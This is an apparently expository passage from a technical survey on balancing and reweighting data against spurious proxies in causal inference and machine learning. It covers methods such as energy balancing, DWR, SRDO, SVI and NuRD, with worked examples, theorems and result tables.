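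*Distributional Balancing for Causal Inference* (Santra, Chen and Park, 2026) treats energy distance and MMD as special cases of one family, whose members differ in the weight they give to each frequency. The faster this weight falls at high frequencies, the smoother the outcome function must be for the paper's guarantee to hold. MMD with a Gaussian kernel requires the function to be infinitely differentiable, which is a strong assumption, while energy distance allows rougher functions.

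Santra and colleagues also ran simulations with ten independent normal covariates. They estimated a treatment effect using an instrument, a variable that encourages some people to take the treatment. The covariates affected who received the encouragement. This dependence was linear on the log-odds scale in one version, while in the other, five of the covariates acted through their absolute values. They repeated each simulation 500 times and had CBPS match only the covariates' means.

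With 1,600 people, the bias in the linear version was −0.001 for CBPS and −0.004 for energy balancing. In the nonlinear version, it was −0.327 for CBPS and −0.015 for energy balancing. CBPS's bias in the nonlinear version was almost the same with 100 people (−0.332), so more data only narrowed its confidence intervals around the wrong answer. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 93% of the time with 100 people, but 54% of the time with 1,600.

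This is strong evidence against matching means alone and weaker evidence against matching moments in general. For a normal variable, C² and |C| are correlated at 0.94, so adding squares to CBPS would probably have removed most of the bias.

Santra and colleagues then estimated how much taking part in a 401(k), an American workplace retirement plan, adds to people's financial assets. The estimate was $12,619 with energy balancing and $5,769 with CBPS. Four estimators that use machine learning to model both the treatment and the outcome gave between $11,792 and $12,802, which supports the higher figure.

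If the proxy in an image is a quantity, such as the percentage of grass, there are no groups to compare. *Inverse Probability Weighting of Count Exposures in the Presence of Missing Data* (2026) describes weights that would suit this case. They minimise the distance covariance between the quantity and the covariates. Two further terms keep the weighted distributions of the quantity and the covariates close to the originals, so the weights can't achieve independence simply by discarding most of the variation.

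The other extension handles large numbers of covariates. *Data adaptive covariate balancing for causal effect estimation for high dimensional data* (2025) minimises an MMD whose kernel comes from a random forest, a collection of decision trees. It builds the forest on one part of the data and computes the weights on the rest. It also penalises the sum of squared weights. When the total weight is fixed, a smaller sum of squares means a larger effective sample size.

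### Decorrelating the features from one another

All of these methods need someone to record or estimate the proxy. Stable learning instead tries to make every input feature independent of every other. *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) analyses its two older methods, DWR and SRDO. DWR (decorrelated weighting regression) chooses sample weights that minimise the squared covariances between pairs of features, whereas SRDO (sample reweighted decorrelation operator) aims for full independence. SRDO resamples each feature separately, which breaks the links between features, and trains a classifier to tell the resampled data from the real data. It uses the classifier to estimate the density ratio between the two, which serves as the sample weight. This is permutation weighting applied to every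 feature at once. Both methods then fit the label by weighted least squares.

Xu and colleagues define the stable features S as the smallest set for which E[Y | S] = E[Y | X]. The remaining features V are unstable. They may be strongly correlated with the label Y, but once S is known, they don't help predict its average. If a cow's shape is enough to identify it, S would describe the shape and V the ground.

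Their main theorem concerns weights that depend only on the features, make them mutually independent and give each a mean of zero. With unlimited data, weighted least squares then gives every unstable feature a coefficient of zero, even when Y depends on S nonlinearly. The proof has three steps:

1. Independent features have zero covariance, so the coefficient of an unstable feature V is E_w[VY]/E_w[V²], where E_w is the weighted average.
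2. The weights depend only on the features, so they don't change E[Y | X], which equals some function g(S). Therefore E_w[VY] = E_w[V g(S)].
3. Because V is independent of S, this equals E_w[V] × E_w[g(S)], which is zero because V has mean zero.

The theorem assumes that every combination of feature values has positive density, so none is impossible. Xu and colleagues consider this reasonable because real data always contain some uncertainty. But a finite sample may still lack a rare combination, and even ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations.

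### Why DWR can leave the proxy in place

Zero covariance is enough for the third step only if g is linear. For example, let S be standard normal, let V = S² − 1 plus independent noise with variance 1, and let Y = S². S causes the label Y, and V is a proxy for it.

S and V are uncorrelated because Cov(S, V) = E[S³] = 0. DWR's objective is therefore zero with equal weights, and changing the weights cannot lower it. Since the covariance is zero, each coefficient in the regression of Y on S and V is the feature's covariance with Y divided by the feature's variance. For V this is 2/3, because Cov(V, Y) = Var(S²) = 2 and Var(V) = 2 + 1 = 3. For S it is zero, because Cov(S, Y) = E[S³] = 0. The fitted model is 1 + (2/3)V, which uses only the proxy and not the feature that determines the label.

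On the training distribution, this model's mean squared error is 2/3, compared with 2 for always guessing the average. If the proxy's relation to S reverses in new data, so that V = 1 − S² plus noise, the model's error rises to 6, three times that of the constant guess.

Exact SRDO weights would give V a coefficient of zero, as the theorem guarantees, but they would also give S a coefficient of zero, because S and S² remain uncorrelated. The model would no longer rely on the proxy, but it would be useless because it would predict 1 every time. Xu and colleagues say it is very rare for a label to depend on a stable feature but be uncorrelated with it. They also prove that for any stable feature, some independence weights give it a non-zero coefficient. Here, weights that make the distribution of S lopsided could do so.

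Adding S² as a feature would solve the problem without weights, because ordinary least squares could then fit Y exactly. In theory, with unlimited data, this kind of reweighting matters only when the model can't represent the true relationship.

Xu and colleagues compared DWR and SRDO on 10,000 simulated cases with five stable and five unstable features. They made two of the unstable features into proxies by preferentially keeping cases in which those features were close to the outcome. In one version, the outcome was linear apart from a product of three stable features, and DWR performed well. In the other, the nonlinear part was a small neural network, and DWR failed to find the stable features when the spurious correlation was strong, while SRDO did much better.

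### The cost of independence in finite samples

Weighting the data to make features fully independent can remove most of the effective sample. If two features are normal with correlation ρ below 0.5, the exact SRDO weights leave an effective sample of √(1 − 4ρ²)/(1 − ρ²) times the original in large samples. This is 88% at ρ = 0.3 and 71% at ρ = 0.4. At ρ = 0.5 or above, the weights have infinite variance, so the effective sample shrinks toward zero as a fraction of the data as more data arrive. Features of the same animal can easily have correlations above 0.5.

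Estimated weights also contain errors. Xu and colleagues bound the squared error of the regression coefficients by a sum of two main terms. One comes from the limited sample and shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The other depends on the squared error of the weights, and more cases shrink it only if they also improve the weights. An unstable feature can therefore keep a non-zero coefficient even in a very large dataset.

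In *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*, Yu, Cui and colleagues (2022) tested these drawbacks on simulated data in which the stable features had correlations of 0.9 with one another. DWR's effective sample size fell to as little as a tenth of the original. With 1,000 cases and a nearly linear outcome, its average error across test environments was 0.586, compared with 0.435 for ordinary regression without weights. DWR's error varied less between environments, but it was higher in nearly all of them, and its highest error in any environment was 0.676, compared with 0.572 for ordinary regression.

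Sparse variable independence (SVI) is a remedy based on the observation that correlations among stable features do no harm. SVI alternates between learning sample weights and fitting a model with a penalty on the number of features used. The fitted model yields a probability μᵢ that each feature i is stable. When SVI next learns weights, it multiplies the covariance of features i and j by 1 − μᵢμⱼ before squaring it. This puts little pressure on the weights to decorrelate two features that are both probably stable, such as horns and hooves, but still pushes them to decorrelate features of the animal from features of the ground. For strongly nonlinear outcomes, SVI uses SRDO weights and does not repeat the steps.

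A theorem in the same paper shows that the penalty selects the stable features with probability approaching 1 if their correlations with the unstable features are weak enough. The proof also requires the unstable features to be uncorrelated with the nonlinear part of the label. For example, if Y = S + S² and V is the proxy above, the penalised regression keeps V because V predicts S², even though V is uncorrelated with S.

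Sample weight averaging, a simpler 2025 method from Yu and colleagues, learns ten sets of weights from different random starting points and averages them. Averaging evens out the extreme weights that different runs give to different cases. For a version of DWR that requires all weighted means and covariances to be exactly zero, the requirements are linear equations in the weights, so an average of solutions is also a solution. If any solution exists, there are infinitely many when the number of cases exceeds p(p + 1)/2 + 1, where p is the number of features. For ten features, this threshold is 56.

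The 2025 paper compares these methods on similar simulated data, again with correlations of 0.9 among the stable features. The table gives the average error over the test environments.

| Method | Nearly linear outcome, 1,000 cases | 2,000 cases | 15,000 cases | Nonlinear outcome, 25,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.393 | 0.388 | 0.382 | 0.249 |
| Feature selection without weights | 0.420 | 0.407 | 0.393 | 0.176 |
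| DWR | 0.600 | 0.464 | 0.391 | – |
| DWR, averaged | 0.507 | 0.407 | 0.375 | – |
| SRDO | 0.405 | 0.410 | 0.428 | 0.231 |
| SRDO, averaged | 0.392 | 0.407 | 0.418 | 0.151 |
| SVI | 0.376 | 0.380 | 0.409 | 0.126 |
| SVI, averaged | 0.359 | 0.376 | 0.340 | 0.109 |

Averaging helped every weighting method, but averaged DWR beat ordinary regression only with 15,000 cases, and only slightly. For the nonlinear outcome, selecting features without weights did better than SRDO alone, so selection probably accounts for much of SVI's advantage there. Weighting helped more when the spurious correlation was stronger. With 25,000 cases and a stronger correlation, the error was 0.498 without weights, 0.469 with SRDO and 0.201 with averaged SRDO.

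These simulations keep the relationship between the features and the label fixed and change only how the features depend on each other, as the theory requires. Real data may not meet this requirement. Yu, Cui and colleagues trained models to predict income from records of white women and tested them on nine other groups defined by race and sex. The methods performed about equally well on the other groups of women. Every method did worse on all five groups of men, although SVI's performance fell the least. If men and women with the same job or education have different incomes, weighting the women's records cannot correct for the difference.

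## Why the proxy can matter again once the input is known

Suppose balancing makes the label Y and the proxy Z independent in the weighted data. A classifier still has to predict Y from the input X, and two independent variables can become dependent once something they both affect is known.

Schrouff and colleagues give a small example that translates easily to the photographs. Suppose the only input is a sensor light that comes on if a scene contains a cow, or grass, or both. A balanced collection of 1,000 scenes has 250 of each kind:

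| | Grass | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 250, light on | 250, light on |
| Penguin | 250, light on | 250, light off |

The light is on in 750 scenes, and 500 of those contain cows. The best prediction is therefore a 2/3 probability of "cow" when the light is on and 0 when it is off. This prediction averages 2/3 on grass and 1/3 on snow, so it depends on the ground even though the ground and the animal are independent. When the light is on, every animal on snow is a cow, compared with half of those on grass.

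A classifier that answers "cow" whenever the light is on gets every penguin on grass wrong and everything else right, so its accuracy is 75%. If 95% of the penguins in a new collection stand on grass, its accuracy falls to 52.5%.

### A worked example with normal variables

Puli and colleagues use a continuous example to motivate their method, nuisance-randomized distillation (NuRD). Y is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other variables follow from it:

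- Z = aY + noise with variance 0.5
- X₁ = Y − Z + noise with variance 1.5
- X₂ = Y + Z + noise with variance 0.5

The noise terms are normal and independent. The number a sets how the proxy relates to the label, and the data are balanced when a = 0.

At a = 0, X₁ has variance 3, X₂ has variance 2, their covariance is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and each has covariance 1 with Y. The weights of the best linear predictor therefore satisfy 3w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1 and 0.5w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, which gives

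0.261X₁ + 0.435X₂ = 0.696Y + 0.174Z + noise.

No nonlinear rule does better, because the variables are jointly normal. (The paper's appendix has weights of 0.2 and 0.4 because it treats the errors in X₁ and X₂ as independent, although both contain the noise in Z.)

Adding X₁ and X₂ in equal amounts would cancel Z. But X₁ has three times as much noise as X₂, so the best rule gives more weight to X₂, and its prediction still contains some of Z. Once X is known, Y and Z have a correlation of −0.32, so using Z as well as X could reduce the squared error from 0.304 to 0.273.

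The next table gives the squared error of four rules as the proxy's relation to the label changes.

| Rule | a = 1 | a = 0 | a = −1 | a = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule for a = 1 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 3.10 |
| Best rule for a = 0 (balanced) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 1.21 |
| (X₁ + X₂)/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Always guess 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Balancing helps a lot if the training data had a = 1, but it doesn't make the predictor safe. The covariance of X₂ with Y is 1 + a, which is negative when a is below −1, but the balanced rule still gives X₂ a positive weight. At a = −4, the term 0.174Z cancels 0.696Y exactly, so the prediction is pure noise. The balanced rule does worse than ignoring the input whenever a is below −3.36 or above 6.86.

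The sum X₁ + X₂ equals 2Y plus noise, so its error is the same for every a. But at a = 1, where the proxy helps, the sum does worse than both of the other fitted rules.

### Uncorrelating representations

Puli and colleagues consider a family of distributions P(Y)P(Z | Y)P(X | Y, Z) in which only P(Z | Y), the relation between label and proxy, can change. They call a representation R of the input uncorrelating if Y ⊥ Z | R under the balanced distribution Q. Despite the name, this is conditional independence, not zero correlation.

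If R is uncorrelating, then for any value z that can occur together with R = r,

Q(Y | r) = Q(Y | r, z) = P(Y)P(r | Y, z) / Σ P(y)P(r | y, z),

where the sum runs over the values y of the label. Everything on the right is the same throughout the family, so a change in the relation between Y and Z cannot invalidate the prediction. Puli and colleagues prove that its expected log-likelihood is never lower than that of ignoring the input. The difference between the two is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and this cannot be negative.

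Their main theorem says which uncorrelating representation is best. Suppose R* is uncorrelating and, for every other uncorrelating R, Y ⊥ R | Z, R* under Q. In words, once R* and the proxy are known, no other uncorrelating representation adds anything about the label. Then:

1. R* has at least as high an expected log-likelihood as every other uncorrelating representation, on every distribution in the family.
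2. R* carries at least as much information about Y in the balanced data as any of them.
3. Any uncorrelating representation that carries as much information as R* performs equally well on every distribution.

For the cows and penguins, R* could be the animal cut out of its background. In practice, the second and third parts let someone search for the best representation using the balanced data alone. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that such an R* exists.

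A proxy that is fully visible in the input is less of a problem than one that is partly hidden. If X determines Z, then Z cannot vary once X is known, so Y ⊥ Z | X holds automatically and the whole input is uncorrelating. Suppose the classifier with the sensor light also receives the ground as input. On snow, the light now identifies the animal perfectly. On grass, the light is always on, so the classifier has to guess at random. Its accuracy is 75% in the balanced collection and stays at 75% if 95% of the cows stand on snow and 95% of the penguins on grass.

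This classifier relies on the proxy, since moving a penguin from snow to grass can change its answer, but this does no harm. A counterfactually invariant classifier would have to give every scene the same answer. Moving a cow switches the scene between "light on, grass" and "light on, snow", so those two must get the same answer. Moving a penguin switches it between "light on, grass" and "light off, snow", so those must match too. The invariant classifier would therefore be right half of the time. Puli and colleagues construct a similar case to prove that the best uncorrelating representation sometimes has to depend on the proxy. Forbidding all reliance on the proxy can therefore discard useful context.

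### NuRD in practice

NuRD first balances the data, either with weights or by generating new examples. It then learns a representation R and a predictor that maximise

E[log p(Y | R)] − λ I(Y, R; Z),

where the average is over the balanced data and λ sets the strength of the penalty. I is mutual information, which is zero only if the pair (Y, R) is independent of Z. A second network estimates it by the same shuffling trick as permutation weighting.

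The penalty is stricter than the theory requires, because it also rules out harmless representations that depend on Z. Puli and colleagues chose it partly because training with the weaker penalty can get stuck on a representation of the background alone, which is uncorrelating but useless.

A 2021 test of NuRD used data whose correlation was reversed between training and test. For example, 90% of the waterbirds had a water background in the training set, but only 10% did in the test set. The proxy for Waterbirds and the chest X-rays was the border of the image, so nobody had to label the backgrounds. The table gives accuracy on the reversed test data, where guessing gets 50%.

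| Data | Standard training (%) | NuRD with weights (%) | Comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated normal variables | 39 | 58 | 62, best linear uncorrelating representation |
| Red and green digits | 10 | 75 | 75, best possible without colour |
| Waterbirds | 66 | 83 | 90, trained on data without the correlation |
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | 37 | 61 | – |

These are large gains over standard training, but it's unclear how much came from the penalty and how much from the balancing. On Waterbirds, ordinary training on genuinely balanced data reached 90%, so dependence given the input is probably not the main difficulty there. Zaazou and Thomas's encoder has since made the benchmark much easier.

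*Meta Learning Not to Learn* (McConnell, 2025) extends NuRD to models that learn from many related tasks. In its simulations, giving a model more information about its task improved its predictions when the correlation between label and proxy stayed as it was in training, but made them much worse when that correlation changed. The inputs were sums of the task's offset, the label and the proxy. Knowing the offset lets a model measure the mixture of label and proxy more precisely, so it relies more on the proxy. With a NuRD penalty that took the task information into account, the same information improved predictions in both settings. The experiments used only synthetic data, and in each one a perfect representation was known to exist.

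### When balancing is enough

Schrouff and colleagues (2024) ask when training on balanced data is enough by itself. They divide the input into three parts: A, related to the label but not causally to the proxy; B, related to the proxy but not causally to the label; and M, related to both. For the photographs, A is the animal's shape and B is the ground. M could be the colour of the animal's fur, if it varies with habitat.

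They prove that balancing succeeds if two conditions hold in the original data:

1. (B, M) ⊥ (Y, A) | Z. Once the proxy is known, the background and the mixed features contain no further information about the label or the animal.
2. A ⊥ Z | Y. Among animals of the same kind, shape doesn't depend on the ground.

The first condition ensures that the best predictor on the balanced data uses only A. The second ensures that A relates to Y in the same way regardless of the proxy. The predictor then has the same average loss on every distribution in the family, and no other predictor has a lower one. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they describe the ideal predictor, which a trained network may not match.

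Schrouff and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, where the label was whether the digit was at least 5. They replaced the top of each image with coloured noise, which was red for 95% of the small digits and 10% of the large ones. In a second version, a green cross on the left or right of the image was also correlated with the label, but they balanced only the colour. In the entangled version, the noise had one colour if the digit was small and Z was 0, and the other colour otherwise. They also predicted whether readers had found an Amazon review helpful, using one of two artificial suffixes added to common words as the proxy.

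| Data | Accuracy on training distribution | Accuracy without the correlations | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, not balanced | 0.937 | 0.717 | 0.380 |
| Coloured digits, balanced | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.836 |
| Digits with a second proxy, colour balanced | 0.769 | 0.647 | 0.555 |
| Entangled digits, balanced | 0.903 | 0.672 | 0.000 |
| Reviews, only classes balanced | 0.658 | 0.558 | 0.092 |
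| Reviews, jointly balanced | 0.574 | 0.583 | 0.399 |

The plain coloured digits meet both conditions, and balancing more than doubled worst-group accuracy. A linear probe recovered the colour almost perfectly from the unbalanced model's representation but did no better than chance on the balanced model's.

The entangled digits fail the first condition because the colour is still informative about the label after Z is known. The pattern is the same as with the sensor light. In training, one of the colours appeared only on small digits, so using it helped the model predict the label. At test time the colour depended on Z alone, so large digits could have that colour too. An overall accuracy of 0.672 is about what we would expect if the model got all of those digits wrong and about 90% of the other three groups right. But the figure of 0.000 is worse than the theory implies, because the test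 changed how the colour was produced as well as how often Z accompanied Y.

### Balancing does not delete a causal link

The reviews fail the second condition because the text comes first and influences the rating, whereas an animal causes its photograph. For the coloured digits, balancing has the same effect as cutting the path that links proxy and label while leaving everything else alone. People often assume this equivalence, but it doesn't hold for the reviews.

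Suppose that half of all reviews are well written and half concern popular products, independently of each other. Readers rate a review helpful 90% of the time if it is well written and its product is popular, 50% if only one of these is true, and 10% if neither is. The label Y is the rating, and the proxy Z is the product's popularity. Helpful reviews of popular products are common, so joint balancing gives them a low weight of 0.71, and 64% of them are well written. Unhelpful reviews of popular products get a weight of 1.67, and only 17% of them are well written. After balancing, well-written reviews carry 40% of the weight among reviews of popular products and 60% among reviews of unpopular ones. Balancing has therefore made writing quality and popularity dependent, whereas cutting the causal link from popularity to rating would have left them independent.

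Balancing the data can undermine a training penalty that Veitch and colleagues recommend for tasks where the text influences the label. The penalty pushes the model's output to be independent of popularity, f(X) ⊥ Z. In the original data, a model can satisfy this while making full use of writing quality. Balancing makes writing quality predictive of popularity, so the penalty then pushes the model to discard some of the information about quality that it should be using.

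Schrouff and colleagues saw this on the Amazon reviews. On the original data, medium to high penalty strengths made accuracy almost constant across test sets with different correlations. On the balanced data, medium strengths made accuracy vary more, and it was lower overall at similar penalties.

Joint balancing without a penalty was still useful for the reviews. Schrouff and colleagues describe the drop from 0.658 to 0.574 as a large loss, but the 0.658 comes from data in which the proxy still helped. On data without the correlation, the jointly balanced model was slightly more accurate and did far better in the worst group.

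### Proxies that nobody balanced

In the digits with a green cross, the cross was on one side for 80% of the small digits and on the other for 90% of the large ones, so its position still predicted the label well after the colour was balanced. Adding a penalty to make the output independent of colour within each class reduced worst-group accuracy to chance. Schrouff and colleagues suggest that the model had come to rely entirely on the cross. On the entangled digits, the same penalty raised worst-group accuracy markedly.

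They use this contrast to diagnose failures on CelebA, where blond hair is the label and gender is the proxy. They evaluate all the models on balanced data.

| Training | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.791 | 0.314 |
| Balanced data | 0.839 | 0.674 |
| Balanced data, pretrained network | 0.874 | 0.726 |
| Original data with a penalty | 0.813 | 0.146 |

Balancing closed much of the gap but not all of it. Pretraining on other images helped a little, so a poor representation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The penalty lowered worst-group accuracy, as it had with the green cross, and Schrouff and colleagues infer that CelebA contains another proxy. That is plausible but not certain, because they found no strong correlation between the label and any other recorded attribute in the balanced data, and the result with the penalty varied a lot between runs (standard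 deviation 0.172).

An earlier result may have the same cause. According to Schrouff and colleagues, *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang et al., 2019) showed that balancing did not reduce bias amplification, in which a model's predictions link the label to gender more strongly than its training data do. Wang's group suspected that unrecorded features accompanying gender were the cause, and work in 2024 confirmed this.

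The unbalanced proxy can also be a combination of features that are each balanced. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a toy example from sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is favourable:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word is correlated with the sentiment. But each pair of words determines the sentiment, just as two bits determine their parity. A model could memorise the pairs without learning what the words mean. It would then misclassify "not very good" because that phrase contains "very good", and it would have no basis for classifying "good" alone.

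Balancing the pairs as well would remove this shortcut, but the pairs are the only signal in the four texts above, so there would be nothing left to learn. More generally, if the longest document has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words leaves nothing that predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing removes all the shortcuts and keeps enough signal. We can't tell from the statistics alone which combinations to balance, because "very good" is both a shortcut and an ordinary expression of approval.

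Schwartz and Stanovsky also point to an arms race between datasets and models. Researchers made several language benchmarks by deleting every example that was easy for an existing model, yet accuracy on one of them, HellaSwag, rose from 47% for the first models to 93% by 2021. They attribute such gains to subtler shortcuts, though better understanding could also explain the scores. They recommended moving from training on large balanced datasets to giving models few or no examples of a task, which has since become the usual way to use language models.

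### Merged hospital data

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *When More is Less*, training networks on four public collections of chest X-rays. For nine diagnostic labels, they compared training on one hospital's images with training on two hospitals' images combined. They tested both models on images from both hospitals and recorded the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis.

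Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings, even though it made the training data more like the test data. Merging the data makes the hospital a proxy for the diagnosis because diseases are more common in some collections than in others. Pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), for instance, appears in 9.25% of the images in one collection and 0.31% in another. The hospital is also easy to recognise, since a network could tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy using a patch of 8 by 8 pixels.

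In 37 of the 47 settings, accuracy rose on images where guessing the label from the hospital would give the right answer, and fell on the rest. This is good evidence that the networks were using the hospital.

Compton and colleagues then discarded healthy cases from one hospital until the disease was equally common in both. This balancing did better than merging without balancing in 45 of the 47 settings, but better than training on one hospital in only 33. In the 61 settings where merging had already helped, balancing made the result worse 26 times. Part of the problem is that balancing discards data. When the size of the training set was held fixed, the share of settings with a decrease fell from 27% to 16%.

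The theory behind NuRD may explain the remaining failures. If the hospital can't be identified with certainty from an image, the hospital and the disease can be dependent once the image is known. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The hospital could be correctly predicted from those models' representations 93% of the time, compared with 99% for the other labels. This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single diagnosis.

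### Removing the proxy can raise the error

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that deleting the proxy from the input to avoid these difficulties can make predictions worse, even if the other features determine the label exactly and are left intact. This can happen because, when a model has more features than training examples, the examples don't cover every direction in feature space, and the model's predictions along the uncovered directions are guesses.

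Suppose two legitimate features, c₁ and c₂, determine Y = 2c₁ + 2c₂ and Z = c₁ + αc₂. The training data contain one example, with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0, so Z = 1 and Y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this example perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent does in linear regression when it starts from zero.

Without the proxy, the fitted model is 2c₁, which leaves out c₂. With the proxy, it is c₁ + Z, because weights of 1 and 1 have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 2. Substituting the formula for Z gives 2c₁ + αc₂. The correct weight on c₂ is 2, so the model with the proxy is closer whenever α is between 0 and 4, and exactly right at α = 2. Outside that range, deleting the proxy reduces the error.

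Balancing the data so that the proxy has no covariance with the target does not guarantee that a model will ignore the proxy. In another of their examples, four features determine the target, Y = c₁ + c₃, and the proxy, Z = c₁ + c₂ − c₃ − c₄. The two training examples are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Z is 1 for both, so it has no covariance with Y, which is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The model that fits both examples with the smallest weights predicts Y as c₁ without the proxy and as (2c₁ − c₂ + Z)/3 with it.

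| Test examples | Squared error without Z | Squared error with Z |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| (0, 0, 1, −2) and (0, 0, 0, −1) | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Both test sets have the same values of Y and Z as the training set, but deleting the proxy helps on the first and hurts on the second. Khani and Liang prove that, with at least four features and fewer examples than features, the values of Y and Z alone do not determine whether deleting the proxy will reduce the error. The exception is when one is a multiple of the other, in which case deleting the proxy never helps.

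They found similar effects in neural networks trained on CelebA, on online comments labelled for toxicity and on modified digits. Removing the proxy lowered average accuracy, though accuracy changes for individual groups ranged from a 30% increase to a 7% decrease. Removing one proxy could also make a model rely more on another. For example, a model trained to recognise lipstick became more sensitive to earrings when it could no longer use hair colour.

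Keeping the proxy also had a drawback, since the full model became much less accurate when the proxy changed at test time. The proposed remedy uses the full model to label new, unlabelled examples, then trains a second model on them without access to the proxy. The second model kept about the same average accuracy and was robust to changes in the proxy.

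## Why a trained network may not follow the balanced data

Even if the best predictor for the balanced data ignores the proxy, training may produce a different one. Balancing weights make some mistakes count more than others. But a large network can often fit every training photograph, and once it makes no mistakes on them, the weights matter much less. Other properties of the training process then determine how the network treats new photographs.

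### How a weight loses its effect

Suppose a model with a single input x is trained on a cow at x = 1 and a penguin at x = −1. Its score is θx + b, and a positive score means "cow". An example's margin m is its score if it is a cow and the negative of its score if it is a penguin, so m is positive when the answer is right. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which is close to e^(−m) when m is large. Since w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)), weighting an example by w at large m has nearly the same effect on the loss as reducing its margin by ln w.

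If the cow has a weight of 10, the total loss is about 10e^(−θ−b) + e^(−θ+b). For a given θ, this is lowest at b = ½ ln 10, which puts the boundary between the two answers at x = −(ln 10)/(2θ). The weight therefore moves the boundary from 0 to −0.58 when θ = 2, but only to −0.12 when θ = 10 and −0.012 when θ = 100. Training keeps increasing θ, because larger scores reduce the loss on examples that the model already classifies correctly. In a linear model with many parameters, the shift is roughly ln w divided by the norm of the parameters, so it vanishes as the norm grows.

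Training converges to the max-margin classifier, whose boundary leaves the widest possible gap to the nearest examples. This boundary depends only on where the examples are, so reweighting or duplicating them does not move it. Discarding photographs can move it, because the discarded ones may include some of the nearest examples.

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, drew attention to this effect in nonlinear networks. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. By the end, there was no clear relationship between the weights and that number. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed about a test image, compared with 78% of models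 that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% is slightly inflated because each of the 17 answers was a majority vote over nine runs.

The same thing happened when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared parameters to the loss, restored some of the weights' influence. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, also restored some. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not restore any.

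Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, showed how fast the effect of importance weights fades in linear models. If a linear boundary can separate the classes, the distance from the max-margin direction after t steps is at most proportional to 1/log t. In the example with one input, halving the shift that remains after t steps means training for roughly t² steps in total. If no linear boundary can separate the classes, the importance weights have a lasting effect on the solution.

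### When the model can fit every photograph

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove a more general result. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is standard training without weights.) Their theorem covers fixed weights, such as joint balancing weights, and weights that change during training, such as those in group DRO, which keeps raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss.

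The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training examples:

1. The gradient for one example is a multiple of its input. Each training step therefore adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters, whatever the weights are.
2. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels exactly.
3. Weighted and unweighted training that start from the same point must therefore end at the same parameters, provided that both reach zero training error.

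An invented example shows how this can affect training on a balanced dataset. It uses the earlier collection of 100 photographs, with 45 of each typical combination and 5 of each exception. Every photograph has a shape value of +1 for a cow or −1 for a penguin, and a ground value of +3 for grass or −3 for snow. Each also has its own coordinate, which represents its unique details and equals 10 for that photograph and 0 for the others. A linear model starts from zero and learns to output +1 for cows and −1 for penguins. The table gives its scores for new cows, whose unique details were not in the training data. A negative score means the model classifies the cow as a penguin.

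| Training | New cow on grass | New cow on snow |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.80 | −0.21 |
| Balancing weights | 0.80 | −0.21 |
| Strong L2 penalty, no weights | 0.40 | −0.28 |
| Strong L2 penalty, balancing weights | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Five photographs in each cell, no weights | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Ground values of ±1, no weights | 0.64 | 0.17 |

With or without weights, the unpenalised model fits all 100 training photographs exactly and misclassifies every new cow on snow. It classifies the typical photographs by the ground and the exceptions by their unique details. Discarding 80 photographs fixes this but wastes most of the data.

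The penalty in the table is 1,000 times the sum of squared parameters, added to the weighted sum of squared errors. The weights on the errors affect the result because the penalty stops the model from fitting the data. The training cows' scores fall from 1 to 0.19 on grass and 0.34 on snow. Zhai and colleagues prove that, for very wide networks with squared loss, a penalty can't give the weights much effect while the model still fits the data. If the training loss still falls below ε, the penalised model's outputs differ from those of ordinary training by at most a multiple of √ε.

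They demonstrated both results on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Standard training, fixed weights and group DRO all reached the same parameters, and still did with an L2 coefficient of 0.1. With a coefficient of 10, the three methods reached different parameters, and none fitted the training data.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. The model must be linear or a very wide fully connected network, the sample weights must settle at positive values, and training must continue indefinitely with a small enough step size. Such wide networks hardly change their internal features during training, whereas ordinary networks learn new ones. For logistic loss without a penalty, the result covers only linear models. The theorem therefore explains how sample weighting can fail, but not whether it will fail in a particular network that stops training after 50 epochs.

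Early stopping may help, since reweighting has its largest effect early in training. Zhai and colleagues accept that it helps on some easy tasks, but cite larger comparisons on real data in which reweighting with early stopping did not significantly beat standard training.

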